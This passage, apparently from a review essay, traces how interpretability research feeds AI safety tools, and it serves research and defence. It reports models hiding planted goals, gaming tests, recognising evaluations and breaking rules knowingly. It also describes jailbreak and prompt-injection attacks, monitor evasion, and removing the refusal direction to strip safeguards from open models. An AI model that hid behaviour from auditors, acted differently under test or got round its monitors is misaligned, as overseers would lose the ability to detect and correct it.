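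When a developer can get balanced data, ordinary training on it works as well as SHIFT. SHIFT is meant for cases where no such data exist, which may include models that learn to please their human raters. Marks and colleagues didn't compare it with deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, a simple fix for anyone who already suspects gender bias. People using SHIFT don't need to suspect anything in advance, but they must recognize the unwanted cue when they see it.

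SHIFT used no earlier language-model circuit. Marks and colleagues credit the idea to work on CLIP, a model that connects images and text, where other researchers had switched off undesired attention heads. They present their method as a response to the limits of findings like induction heads and factual recall, which concern components with so many roles that the results are hard to apply. They also tried SHIFT with neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. The neuron result doesn't contradict the poor result for SAEs in MIB, which tested whether features isolate a variable, not whether a person can understand them. SHIFT's biography classifier also became a test case when *Decoding Dark Matter* (2024) built circuits for it to try out a new kind of SAE.

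### Heads that refuse and heads that continue

Safety training teaches chat models to refuse harmful requests, and several teams have looked for the attention heads involved. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) builds on a 2024 finding by Arditi and colleagues that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls refusal. Huang and Zhang's team computed this direction by subtracting the average activations on harmless prompts from those on harmful ones, then scored each head by how far its output points along it. In four chat models, refusal depended heavily on a small share of the heads, and successful jailbreak prompts reduced those heads' contribution.

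Huang and colleagues responded by switching off heads at random during training, so that the model had to learn to refuse without relying on any particular head. Wang and colleagues had suspected that similar random disabling produced the backup heads in GPT-2 Small, which made that model harder to understand, but Huang's team wanted the redundancy. They report considerably better resistance to several common jailbreaks, with little loss of usefulness. They reused the finding about the refusal direction, but no circuit. The training doesn't need the list of important heads, because it treats every head alike. A developer could have tried it without any interpretability research, although the concentration of refusal in a few heads gave a good reason to.

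In *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal*, Deng, Yang and colleagues (2026) examined jailbreaks that exploit a model's tendency to continue the text it is given. They used path patching to find influential heads in two models of about 7 billion parameters, then switched the heads off one at a time. They found that some heads supported refusal and others supported continuing the text. The refusal heads differed in function between the models, mainly detecting harmful requests in Llama-2 and producing refusals in Qwen2.5, so a list or description of these heads from one model would have misled a team working on the other.

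Their defence, like the method Gema and colleagues built on retrieval heads, combines several runs of the model at every step:

new logits = normal logits + α × (logits with refusal heads amplified − logits with continuation heads amplified)

This takes three runs for each token, so they also trained a copy of the model to imitate the result in one run. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, and the score on IFEval, a test of how well a model follows instructions.

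| Version | Attacks succeeding, Llama-2 | IFEval, Llama-2 | Attacks succeeding, Qwen2.5 | IFEval, Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 26% | 31.6% | 36% | 72.5% |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 8% | 26.3% | 18% | 59.2% |
| Defence with random heads | 24% | 28.8% | 30% | 65.1% |
| Defence with the identified heads | 11% | 29.8% | 9% | 61.6% |
| Single-run copy | 9% | 31.4% | 8% | 71.9% |

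Intervening on random heads did little, so locating the right ones mattered. Fine-tuning without interpretability stopped about as many attacks in Llama-2 but fewer in Qwen2.5, and it harmed instruction following more in both. The single-run copy had the best balance between stopping attacks and following instructions. Some of that advantage may come from learning by imitation, since the researchers didn't train a copy to imitate a model made safe by another method.

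Deng and colleagues cite Olsson and colleagues as evidence that individual attention heads have recognizable roles, but they found their continuation heads from scratch rather than starting from induction heads. They also mention ASGuard, a 2026 method that scales the heads responsible for a jailbreak that works by changing a request's tense.

### Attention and prompt injection

Prompt injection is partly a problem of attention, because the model follows instructions in a web page or document that it should only read. *Attention is All You Need to Defend Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Zhong, Miao and colleagues, 2025) presents Rennervate, a defence in which a trained detector uses a model's attention to each token while it writes its reply. The detector identifies the tokens in an injected instruction and deletes them, so the model can still finish the user's task. The team reports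 better results than 15 commercial and academic defences on five models and six datasets. Simple alternatives such as paraphrasing the prompt did worse against the more advanced attacks. The detector learned from labelled examples which attention patterns matter, and it doesn't depend on induction heads, which the paper mentions only once, in a list of known head types.

Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, changed the model's attention directly. The developer's software marks each token as trusted, like the user's request, or untrusted, like a web page. Every head has its own learned gates, numbers between 0 and 1 that multiply its attention to each kind of token. If a head divides its attention equally between a request and an injected instruction, and its gate for untrusted text is 0.01, the request gets 99% of the attention after the weights are rescaled to sum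 to 1. Other heads can still attend to the untrusted text, so the model can summarize it. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 needs only 46,080 gates.

The researchers mainly compared the gates with SecAlign++, a leading defence that fine-tunes the model without using interpretability. They trained another model to write injections to get past each defence. The strongest attacker succeeded 99% of the time against the unprotected Llama, 82% against SecAlign++ and 1% against the gates. For a smaller OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, the figures were 97%, 85% and 10%. An attacker with full access to that model could still break the gates, but needed about three times as much computing power to succeed half the time. Against fixed attacks on AI agents, the gates and SecAlign++ performed about equally well.

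This is the strongest defensive result among these studies, but it relies little on any particular circuit. Shilov and colleagues cite the copying heads that Elhage and colleagues described, along with later work on heads that suppress copying or follow instructions, as a reason for each head to have its own gates. They didn't locate any of those heads before training the gates, and they used ablation only afterwards to study what the gates had learned.

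### Long replies and varied prompts

Path patching works best when two prompts differ in one respect and the answer is a single word. Safety problems rarely take that form. A model can be sycophantic without starting its reply with "Apologies", and it can begin with a refusal and then comply. A search based on the first word finds the attention heads that affect that word, but other heads may matter later in the reply. Each token the model writes also becomes part of its input, so a small early change can alter everything that follows. Deng and colleagues limited replies to 32 tokens, which is long enough to catch an immediate refusal but not a reply that turns harmful in its second paragraph.

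Patching also copies a value from one prompt to the matching position in another. This is easy with templates but much harder with ordinary conversations, where there may be no matching position. For free text, Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over all positions, which shows which features matter but not where in the text they act. Orgad and colleagues argue that interpretability results may not carry over to real use, partly because studies focus on single next-token predictions, and they point to recent work on finding circuits in prompts of varying length. They also cite AxBench, a benchmark in which prompting and fine-tuning often steered models better than interpretability methods did.

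The sycophancy study tested whether its result carried over to a second set of questions, in which users gave an opinion about politics, philosophy or language research before asking for the model's view. The original Llama-2-13B agreed with them 83.5% of the time and the version with 64 retrained heads 81.3% of the time, so nearly all of the improvement had disappeared. Full fine-tuning did hardly better, at 80.7%, which suggests that the narrow training data probably contributed as much to the poor result as the choice of heads.

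Ordinary fine-tuning, as in SecAlign++, can have even more trouble with unfamiliar prompts than attention gates do. Both used similar sets of single-turn requests for training. Llama 3.3 scored 56.3% on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of general knowledge, when the prompt included five worked examples. It scored 54.8% with the gates and only 16.1% with SecAlign++. Shilov and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning millions of weights taught the model habits specific to the training format, and that training far fewer gates left less room for the model to learn them.

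## Tracing backwards from the safety tools developers use

Most safety studies that use patching or circuit discovery are laboratory experiments, but AI companies also use interpretability tools on the models they release. Their papers usually cite the work those tools came from. Tracing these citations back leads mostly to older techniques such as probing and to the general idea that a model represents a concept as a direction in its activations, and rarely to circuit research.

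### Probes that guard Gemini and Claude

Google and Anthropic both use probes to catch people who want help causing serious harm. In its simplest form, such a probe multiplies each token's activations by a set of learned weights to get one score per token, then averages the scores:

probe score = average over all tokens of (weights · activations)

If the score exceeds a threshold, the company can block the request or check it more closely. Running the probe adds almost no compute, because the model has to compute the activations anyway.

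*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Its results informed the probes that Google now runs in public versions of Gemini. The main difficulty was long prompts, where averaging scores over all tokens hides a short harmful passage. For example, if a 10-token passage in a 1,000-token prompt scores 8 on every token and the other 990 tokens score −1, the average is −0.91, which looks harmless. To fix this, the team averaged scores over 10-token windows and used the highest average, which is 8 in this example.

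They tested the probes on prompts of up to about a million tokens and on attacks that another model had disguised as stories. They also prompted ordinary Gemini models to classify the same requests. The overall error in the last column counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare.

| Classifier | False alarms, long ordinary prompts | Long attacks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Overall error |
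|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe that averages all tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.2% |
| Probe with windows | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, prompted | 0.2% | 55.4% | 41.8% | 3.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.0% |

The windowed probe came close to Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, but it missed twice as many disguised attacks. Using the probe first and sending only uncertain cases to Flash gave a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost, although the margins of error were wide. An automated search that tried about 2,500 probe designs arrived at similar ones with about the same accuracy, so the improvement did not depend on knowing how Gemini represents a cyberattack.

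Anthropic's system protects against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe the version built for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A linear probe scores the conversation as Claude writes its reply. If the score is high enough, as it was for about 5.5% of traffic, a second classifier based on the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores:

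final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Training such a probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole conversation. If two conversations began identically and only one turned harmful, ordinary training would push the score for the shared opening towards 50%. Cunningham and colleagues changed the training objective to give most weight to the tokens where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then treat the opening as harmless without a penalty. They also averaged the scores over 16 tokens during training, so that one odd token would not flag a conversation.

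The finished system cost 3.5% as much to run as the previous generation and refused 0.05% of real traffic during a month-long trial. Testers spent about 1,700 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness in 198,000 attempts. That is about a quarter of the earlier system's rate, but the estimate is rough because it rests on a single success. The probe and the second classifier made different mistakes, so combining them worked better than combining two external classifiers.

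Both teams credit linear probing to Alain and Bengio, who introduced it in 2016 to find out what information each layer of a network contains. Kramár and colleagues credit 2001 work on detecting objects in photographs with the idea of running a classifier that needs little compute before one that needs more. Neither team based its probe on a circuit. Kramár's team used a layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham's team used every layer, so it didn't need to locate the representation of a dangerous request, and it found that using fewer layers made the probe worse.

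These probes are connected to circuit research through the people who built them. Arthur Conmy, who co-wrote the paper on the two-names circuit and led the one on automated circuit discovery, co-led the Gemini study. Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda, who studied factual recall, also worked on it. Research on narrow tasks may therefore have helped train people who later built safeguards. That could be a considerable benefit, but citations don't record it because it would have come from the experience of doing the research.

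Whether a company releases a model to the public can now depend on its safeguards against misuse. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, and strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards let the company offer Fable to everyone. Organizations have to apply for access to Mythos.

### The refusal direction and persona vectors

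The finding about refusal by Arditi and colleagues, which Huang's team used to score attention heads, is probably the most widely reused result in this area. Arditi's team calculated the direction in three steps:

1. Give a chat model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, and record the residual stream at the last few tokens before it replies.
2. Average the activations for each set and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. This gives a candidate direction for every layer and token position.
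3. Test the candidates and keep one that affects refusal strongly but changes little else.

To test the result, the team removed the direction from the model's activations. With r as the direction scaled to length 1 and x as an activation vector, the calculation is:

new x = x − (r · x) r

For example, if r is (0.6, 0.8) and x is (5, 5), then r · x is 7. Subtracting 7r from x leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along r. In 13 open chat models with up to 72 billion parameters, removing the direction largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones.

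The team relied on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that models represent many concepts as directions, and on the existing technique of subtracting averages. They didn't need to find a circuit for refusal. Other researchers have acted on this finding about a model's internals, but it isn't narrow in the way that the findings on induction heads and the two-names circuit are. It concerns refusal in response to ordinary requests, which safety researchers already wanted to understand, and it identifies a direction but not the components that produce or read it. The finding was easy to reuse because anyone with a model's weights can repeat the three steps in a new model. This has also allowed hobbyists to strip the safeguards from open models.

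Persona vectors extend the method to character traits. In a 2025 paper, researchers working with Anthropic, including Andy Arditi, started from a description of a trait, such as sycophancy or a tendency to invent facts. A language model wrote instructions that encouraged or discouraged the trait, and questions to ask under both kinds of instruction. The researchers computed a vector for each trait by subtracting the average activations of replies without the trait from those of replies with it. They used the vectors to detect changes in a model's character during fine-tuning and to identify training examples likely to cause them.

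They also tried adding the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning. The vector already pushes the activations towards the trait, so training is less likely to change the weights in that direction. The developer removes the vector before the model is used. The experiments used open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Like the refusal direction, this method comes from earlier work on steering and linear representations.

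Barez and colleagues report that steering vectors extracted from one set of examples often work poorly on related tasks, and that there is no sign when a vector stops working. They recommend using steering to supplement other changes, such as editing a model's knowledge, rather than as a safeguard on its own.

### Features in system cards and at OpenAI

Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe its abilities and the safety tests it went through. Anthropic's cards are the main public record of how developers use interpretability in their own safety assessments. In the alignment assessment in its February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic names three interpretability tools: SAE features, attribution graphs and activation oracles. An activation oracle is a second language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.

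One reason to look inside a model is to find out whether it can tell when it is being tested, since it might then behave better than it would in real use. Mowshowitz quotes the system card on this problem in his commentary *Claude Opus 4.6*. Opus 4.6 mentioned less often than its predecessor that it was being tested, but further analysis suggested that it could often tell tests from real use without saying so, so counting its remarks would have missed this.

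Anthropic's April 2026 card for its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview, includes analyses of the model's internals. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of these methods, describes a sparse autoencoder trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model. Its features included ones for strategic manipulation, guilt over wrongdoing and avoiding suspicion. To find which features influenced the model's behavior, Anthropic used gradients, which estimate how much a small change in a feature would affect the output. According to *Section 4b*, a companion summary of the alignment assessment, the company also used features to flag training transcripts that might involve deception, cheating on tasks or awareness of being tested. Anthropic applied the same approach to Claude Opus 4.7.

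Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that internal analyses indicated the model was aware that some of its actions broke rules. Behaviour alone rarely shows whether a model knew it was breaking a rule, because a model that misunderstood the rule can act the same way. A feature labelled "guilt" isn't conclusive evidence either, because the label is based on the texts that activate the feature and may not describe what it does in a new situation.

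Orgad and colleagues list an earlier Anthropic audit that analysed Claude's activations among their examples of concrete, well-validated interpretability work. They were judging the audit's value, which can be high whether or not it reuses a narrow finding.

In 2025, OpenAI researchers used sparse autoencoders to study emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one kind of bad behaviour, such as writing insecure code, makes it behave badly in unrelated conversations. They compared GPT-4o's activations before and after such training, and one feature that became more active seemed to represent a toxic character. Strengthening this feature made the original model misbehave, and weakening it improved the retrained model's behaviour. This gave the researchers an explanation and a possible warning sign. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples also restored good behaviour, and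 a developer could do that without knowing about the feature.

Barez and colleagues point out that SAEs come from decades of work on sparse coding and dictionary learning, including a well-known 1996 study of natural images. Circuit research had some influence on their use in language models, because researchers who tried to explain circuits in terms of neurons kept finding that one neuron responded to several unrelated things. SAEs were an attempt to get around this. But the influence came from the failure of those explanations, and nobody building an SAE relies on a particular circuit being right.

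Attribution graphs, which grew out of path patching, have the clearest connection to circuit research of any tool in these cards. Anthropic can use them on a new model without assuming it has the same circuits as GPT-2 Small.

### Auditing models with planted behaviours

Nobody has a complete list of the dangerous tendencies in a real model, so it is hard to know whether any of these tools would find one. Researchers therefore plant a behaviour in a model and see whether an auditor can identify it. In the best-known early exercise, from March 2025, Anthropic trained a model to do whatever it believed its reward system would rate highly, even when the ratings were wrong. Four teams then tried to identify this objective. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. Both SAEs and searches of the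 training data helped, so the exercise couldn't show how much interpretability contributed.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison more systematic. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery, secret political loyalty and opposition to AI regulation, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They used two methods to plant each behaviour and two to train the model not to admit to it, which gave 56 models. An auditing agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. An investigation counted as successful if any of the agent's ten final guesses described the planted behaviour.

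| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful audits |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper model writes text for the target to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper model prompts the target to write the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Helper model writes the beginning of the target's reply | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools only change how the auditor prompts the model. They worked mainly because the helper wrote many varied prompts, and the same techniques without a helper did no better than ordinary chat. Tools that read or change the model's internals helped most with models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of the two kinds of training against confession. With those models, the tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to an average of 46.9%. Activation oracles and one kind of steering were the most useful of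 these internal tools. SAEs and the logit lens helped little with any group of models.

Sheshadri and colleagues noticed that some tools produced useful evidence which the agent then failed to use. It consulted the tool too rarely, couldn't separate the useful evidence from the noise, or didn't turn the evidence into a hypothesis. A more capable auditor might get more from the same tools. The team used a small, fast model as its agent, so the results are weaker evidence of what an expert human or a stronger model could do with the tools.

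The tools in AuditBench come from much the same sources as those in the system cards. The steering vectors come from work on subtracting activations for contrasting prompts, the logit lens from a 2020 blog post, and the SAEs from dictionary learning. The successful prompting tools did not come from interpretability research.

### Comparisons with simpler methods

In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported disappointing results from using sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to detect harmful intent in users' requests, including kinds of requests absent from the training data. Ordinary linear probes on the model's activations did this very well. Probes restricted to SAE features did worse, especially on the unfamiliar requests. An SAE reconstructs activations imperfectly and can lose information that a probe needs. The team still thought SAEs were useful for exploring data, but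 gave lower priority to research on improving them. Conmy, Kramár, Nanda and Rohin Shah worked on this study and later on the one about probes for Gemini.

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark, tested how well different methods steer a model and how well they detect a concept in text. Prompting and fine-tuning often beat interpretability methods at steering. In Gemma models with 2 and 9 billion parameters, one of the best detection methods was a simple difference between average activations. SAEs were not competitive at either task. These results support using a model's activations for detection, but they give developers little reason to choose a complicated way of reading them.

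Prompting has weaknesses that such a benchmark doesn't measure. Barez and colleagues note that models may follow instructions less reliably in long conversations. They also note that a prompt leaves the model unchanged, so an attacker who gets around the prompt can still elicit the harmful behaviour.

Activation oracles have had mixed results in their first year. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation* (2026) tested four of them on models trained to keep a secret word. The oracles were right on 17% to 65% of the samples, so an auditor needs to know which answers to trust. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that existing oracles gave vague answers and invented details. Changes to the training made them considerably more pleasant to use but only slightly more capable. Oracles are also hard to test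 because they might reconstruct the original text from the activations and answer from that, in which case an auditor could have read the text instead.

The most informative test is *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026). Adam Karvonen had also led the work that introduced activation oracles. His team looked for odd behaviour that nobody had planted, mostly in models' replies to prompts from real users, and then edited the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program that picks random numbers, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. The program's two inputs were named "max" and "min" but weren't used as a maximum and a minimum. Renaming them "a" and "b" reduced the error to 1 of 30 replies.

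Experiments like this gave the team thousands of claims that a particular edit would change a particular behaviour. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was no more than 15 points. A second model, Claude Opus 4.8, then estimated the probability that each claim was true, given either the conversation alone or the conversation plus the output of an interpretability tool.

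None of the three tools improved the predictor's answers. The tools were activation oracles, SAEs and natural-language autoencoders, which produce a written description of an activation. The result held for two target models and with predictors from three companies, even after Claude Fable 5 spent a night trying to improve how the predictor used the tools. The tools changed the predictor's answers, but the changes for the worse cancelled out the improvements.

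Karvonen and colleagues offer a plausible reason. The tools' output usually included both the detail in the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never a claim that one caused the other. For the edits that mattered, the written descriptions of activations included a causal link only 0.6% of the time. So the predictor still had to guess, much as it would have from the conversation alone.

The team allowed only tools that read activations, so this result doesn't count against activation patching or circuit discovery. A predictor that could change the prompt or the activations might simply have run the experiment whose result it was supposed to predict. But interventions are the interpretability methods designed to answer causal questions, so the study excluded the tools most likely to have helped. The result does raise doubts about the auditing exercises, where the same kinds of tools helped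 with planted behaviours, because narrow training may leave clear traces that natural behaviour lacks.

### Matching methods to safety tasks

In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues list the methods they consider promising for six safety tasks and what matters most in each.

| Safety task | What matters most | Promising methods |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring a model in use | Scale and robustness | Probes, SAEs, circuit discovery |
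| Auditing before release | Finding as many problems as possible, on real cases | Behavioural tests, probes, automated auditing agents |
| Shaping abilities during training | Whether an ability is reliably present or absent | Filtering and tracing training data, interventions during training |
| Correcting harmful or outdated knowledge | Precision and generality | Fact editing, concept erasure, analysis of activations |
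| Steering a model in use | Precision and low cost | Steering vectors, prompting |
| Checking whether stated reasoning is genuine | Level of detail | Edited prompts, circuit discovery, activation patching |

Circuit discovery appears in two rows, but as a method for developers to apply to new behaviours. Only the methods recommended for correcting knowledge draw on a finding about a narrow task, which is factual recall. Several recommendations, such as prompting and filtering training data, require no access to a model's internals.

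For monitoring, Google and Anthropic chose probes, which need little enough compute to check every conversation. The survey gives a hypothetical example of a circuit-based monitor, in which a second model watches which features influence one another and stops the reply if features for explosives begin to influence it. Such a monitor would have to build and interpret a graph for each token, so it would need to be much more accurate than probes to justify the extra compute, and nobody has shown that it is.

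### Counting the sources

The backward trace covers tools that companies have used on their own models and tools that researchers have offered for the same purposes.

| Tool | Main sources | Kind of source |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse probes for Gemini and Claude | Linear probing, cascades of classifiers | Older technique |
| Refusal direction | Linear representation, difference of averages | General idea |
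| Persona vectors | Steering vectors, linear representation | General idea |
| SAE features at Anthropic and OpenAI | Sparse coding and dictionary learning | Older technique |
| Attribution graphs | Circuit tracing, learned features | Circuit method |
| Activation oracles | Training a language model to describe activations | None of these |
| Prompting tools in audits | Ways of sampling from a model | None of these |

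When traced back one step, none of these seven kinds of tool relies on a narrow finding, so the backward rate for findings in this group is zero. One kind does reuse a method from circuit research. The group isn't a random sample, and grouping the tools differently would change the denominator. Including the retrieval-head method against hallucination or the concept-erasure method PISCES would raise the rate above zero, but no company has reported using either to protect a released model.

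A company might also use a narrow finding without reporting it. Kramár and colleagues write that their results informed the probes in production, but those probes may differ from the published ones. *Behold Mythos!*, a news report on Claude Mythos 5, lists the model's size, architecture, training data and training methods as undisclosed. The September 2026 card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 discusses Anthropic's August risk report and links to a redacted version of it. Companies write system cards to describe what a test found, so they have less reason than in a research paper to explain which earlier studies suggested the test or to list the tools that staff tried and abandoned.

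Some of this silence is deliberate, for good reason. Barez and colleagues warn that an attacker who knows which features or circuits a monitor watches can write prompts that avoid activating them, and they advise researchers to consider withholding such details. Describing a safeguard built on a precisely located mechanism would help an attacker more than saying only that a company uses probes. Companies therefore have the most reason to keep secret the tools that are most likely to rely on a narrow finding.

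## The argument that narrow results are foundational, and the argument that they rarely transfer

The safety tools that AI companies describe make little use of findings about narrow tasks, and people draw opposite conclusions from this. Some regard the findings as a foundation that safety work will build on later. Others expect most of them never to be useful outside the tasks they came from.

The disagreement sharpened in December 2025, when Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would work directly on safety problems instead. Neel Nanda, Arthur Conmy and Bilal Chughtai, who had all studied circuits for narrow tasks, helped write the announcement. A few days later, Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the goal of understanding networks completely.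 *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as split into a pragmatic camp and an ambitious one.

### The case for a foundation

The case that narrow results are foundational has five premises, which different people have defended:

1. Models reuse the same parts, both for different behaviours and across different models.
2. Researchers can learn these parts one at a time by studying small tasks.
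3. Explanations accumulate, so later researchers can build on earlier ones.
4. People will need to understand how advanced AI works inside to make it safe.
5. Basic research often pays off late and unpredictably, so a lack of safety uses today is weak evidence against it.

If all five points are true, narrow research is worth doing now even though few safety tools rely on it. The point about late payoffs answers the objection that the research has few uses so far, but it doesn't show that the research is worth doing, because research that will never be useful also has no uses today. The case for narrow research has to rest on the other four points.

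### Parts that recur

Olah and colleagues proposed that similar circuits form in different models, but called the idea "deliberately speculative". It was one of three claims they published together, which they compared to three claims the biologist Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839. Biologists still accept two of Schwann's claims, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong.

Later evidence supports a weaker version of Olah's claim. The same types of component recur across models, such as induction heads in models of very different sizes and name movers in both GPT-2 and Pythia. Individual components transfer much less well. Merullo and colleagues found that two similar tasks in one model shared 78% of their important heads, but less similar tasks shared few. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds that a circuit which reproduces a behaviour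 is generally not the only one that could, so two teams can find different circuits for the same behaviour without either being wrong.

A part can also recur without anyone understanding it well. In the published discussion *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (Greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues, 2023), one participant denied that induction heads exist, if the term means heads that "induction" explains well. Participants guessed that replacing the heads with a short program that only continues exact repetitions would recover 10% to 20% of what they contribute to the model's predictions. The reply was that the heads probably perform many variants of induction, and that finding any recognizable structure was encouraging because models might have been entirely incomprehensible.

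### Parts studied one at a time

Researchers can study parts of a network separately only if they can tell them apart. Networks often represent more concepts in a layer than it has neurons (superposition), so one neuron may respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five, there are effectively 25 connections to untangle. In *Interpretability Dreams*, Olah (2023) described resolving superposition as the focus of Anthropic's attempt to create a foundation for the field. Self-repair also makes parts harder to study separately, since removing one part changes what the others do.

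Gao's answer is to train models whose parts are easier to separate. According to Gao, only half a dozen neurons and attention channels in such a model can explain behaviours about as complex as choosing between two names (a channel is one of the numbers a head computes with). The circuit that Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 Small has 26 heads with 64 channels each, or 1,664 channels, and leaves out the MLP layers. Gao's team also used a somewhat stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with averages over all the training text. Wang and colleagues used averages over sentences from the task, which preserve more of the information the circuit needs.

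This is progress, but it comes from new models that the team built to be interpretable. Even in those models, neurons picked at random are generally much harder to interpret than the ones in the published circuits. Gao accepts that the approach can't scale to the most capable models by itself, and hopes that an interpretable version of GPT-1 would teach researchers how to make an interpretable GPT-2. That would show that a language model can consist of separable parts, but not that the models companies already use do.

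### Three explanations of one toy problem

Several teams have in turn explained how a small network combines shuffles, so their work can help show whether explanations accumulate. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two of the 120 shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in sequence. Mathematicians call a set of operations that combine in this way a group.

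In *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), Chughtai, Chan and Nanda proposed that networks represent each shuffle as a matrix, so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix for the combined shuffle. They found this general method in networks with different architectures and for different groups. But several sets of matrices work, and which ones a given network learned seemed arbitrary. They called these results mixed evidence for universality.

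Later that year, Stander and colleagues concluded in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* that networks trained on shuffles of five and six items use a different algorithm, which sorts shuffles into groupings called cosets. With five cards, for example, one coset contains the 24 shuffles that move the top card to third place. The network works out which cosets contain the answer, and enough of them together identify a single shuffle. Each team had run experiments that it thought confirmed its own account.

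In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wilson Wu and colleagues found structure that both earlier accounts had missed and took a step towards uniting them. They also set a harder test for an explanation, which was whether it could be used to prove a network's accuracy without trying all 14,400 pairs of five-item shuffles. Their own explanation guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained on this task, and checking the proof was about three times as fast as trying every pair. They could get no useful guarantee from the two earlier explanations alone.

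Each team built on the previous work, and the last explanation was better than the first. But this took three teams almost two years, even though the networks have a single hidden layer and every answer to the task is known. More than half of the networks still lacked the 95% guarantee. Anyone who had built on the 2023 explanations would have relied on accounts that were incomplete even though they had passed their tests. Yin and Steinhardt's correction to the research on induction heads suggests the same risk for language models.

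More encouragingly, a puzzle from the two-names circuit led to a broader explanation, though only of one head in GPT-2 Small. Wang and colleagues could only speculate about why some heads lower the score of the correct name. Researchers later examined one of these heads on ordinary text and found that it generally suppresses copying. If earlier layers predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the head lowers that word's score. According to *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a loose version of this description accounts for 77% of the head's effect on the model's predictions, and a more specific one accounts for 30% to 40%.

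### What safety needs from interpretability

*The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025), by Anthropic's CEO Dario Amodei, gives the best-known argument that safety will depend on understanding models. Amodei argues that behaviour is poor evidence about deception because a deceptive model would try to behave well. His long-term aim is a kind of brain scan for models that would probably reveal a wide range of problems, including a tendency to lie or seek power. He acknowledges that knowing a model's concepts and circuits isn't enough to know how to reduce these risks.

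Gao compares partial and full understanding to two ways of finding a bug in software. Printing a few values gives small and possibly misleading clues, while using a debugger may reveal several wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that when developers don't know why a safety method works, they can't tell when it might stop working. This matters more if future AI differs greatly from today's.

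These are good reasons to look inside models, but they don't show that safety work needs explanations of narrow tasks. In Google DeepMind's main example, Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of misaligned behaviour in Anthropic's existing tests unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They had computed the vector from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood very little of what else the model was doing. Google DeepMind notes that the vector itself might have caused some of the bad behaviour, but considers this unlikely.

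A reply to Gao's essay gives a reason such shortcuts may not last. If developers train a model until a monitor stops raising alarms, the model may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. Someone who understood the cause of the bad behavior could correct that cause directly. This is plausible, but nobody has yet used a complete explanation to correct a dangerous tendency in a large model, so there is no evidence that such a correction would be harder to evade.

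### Late payoffs and fast progress

*In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) argues against the pragmatic case using the history of the telescope. By 1600, glassmakers in Murano were grinding lenses for spectacles. In 1609 Galileo used Murano glass to grind better lenses for a telescope, which he showed to the Venetian Senate. The Senate saw its military value and doubled his salary. He then pointed it at the sky, where there was no practical reason to look, and found the moons of Jupiter. Bau, who helped develop the fact-editing method ROME, concludes that researchers should investigate what thinking is even if the answer has no use.

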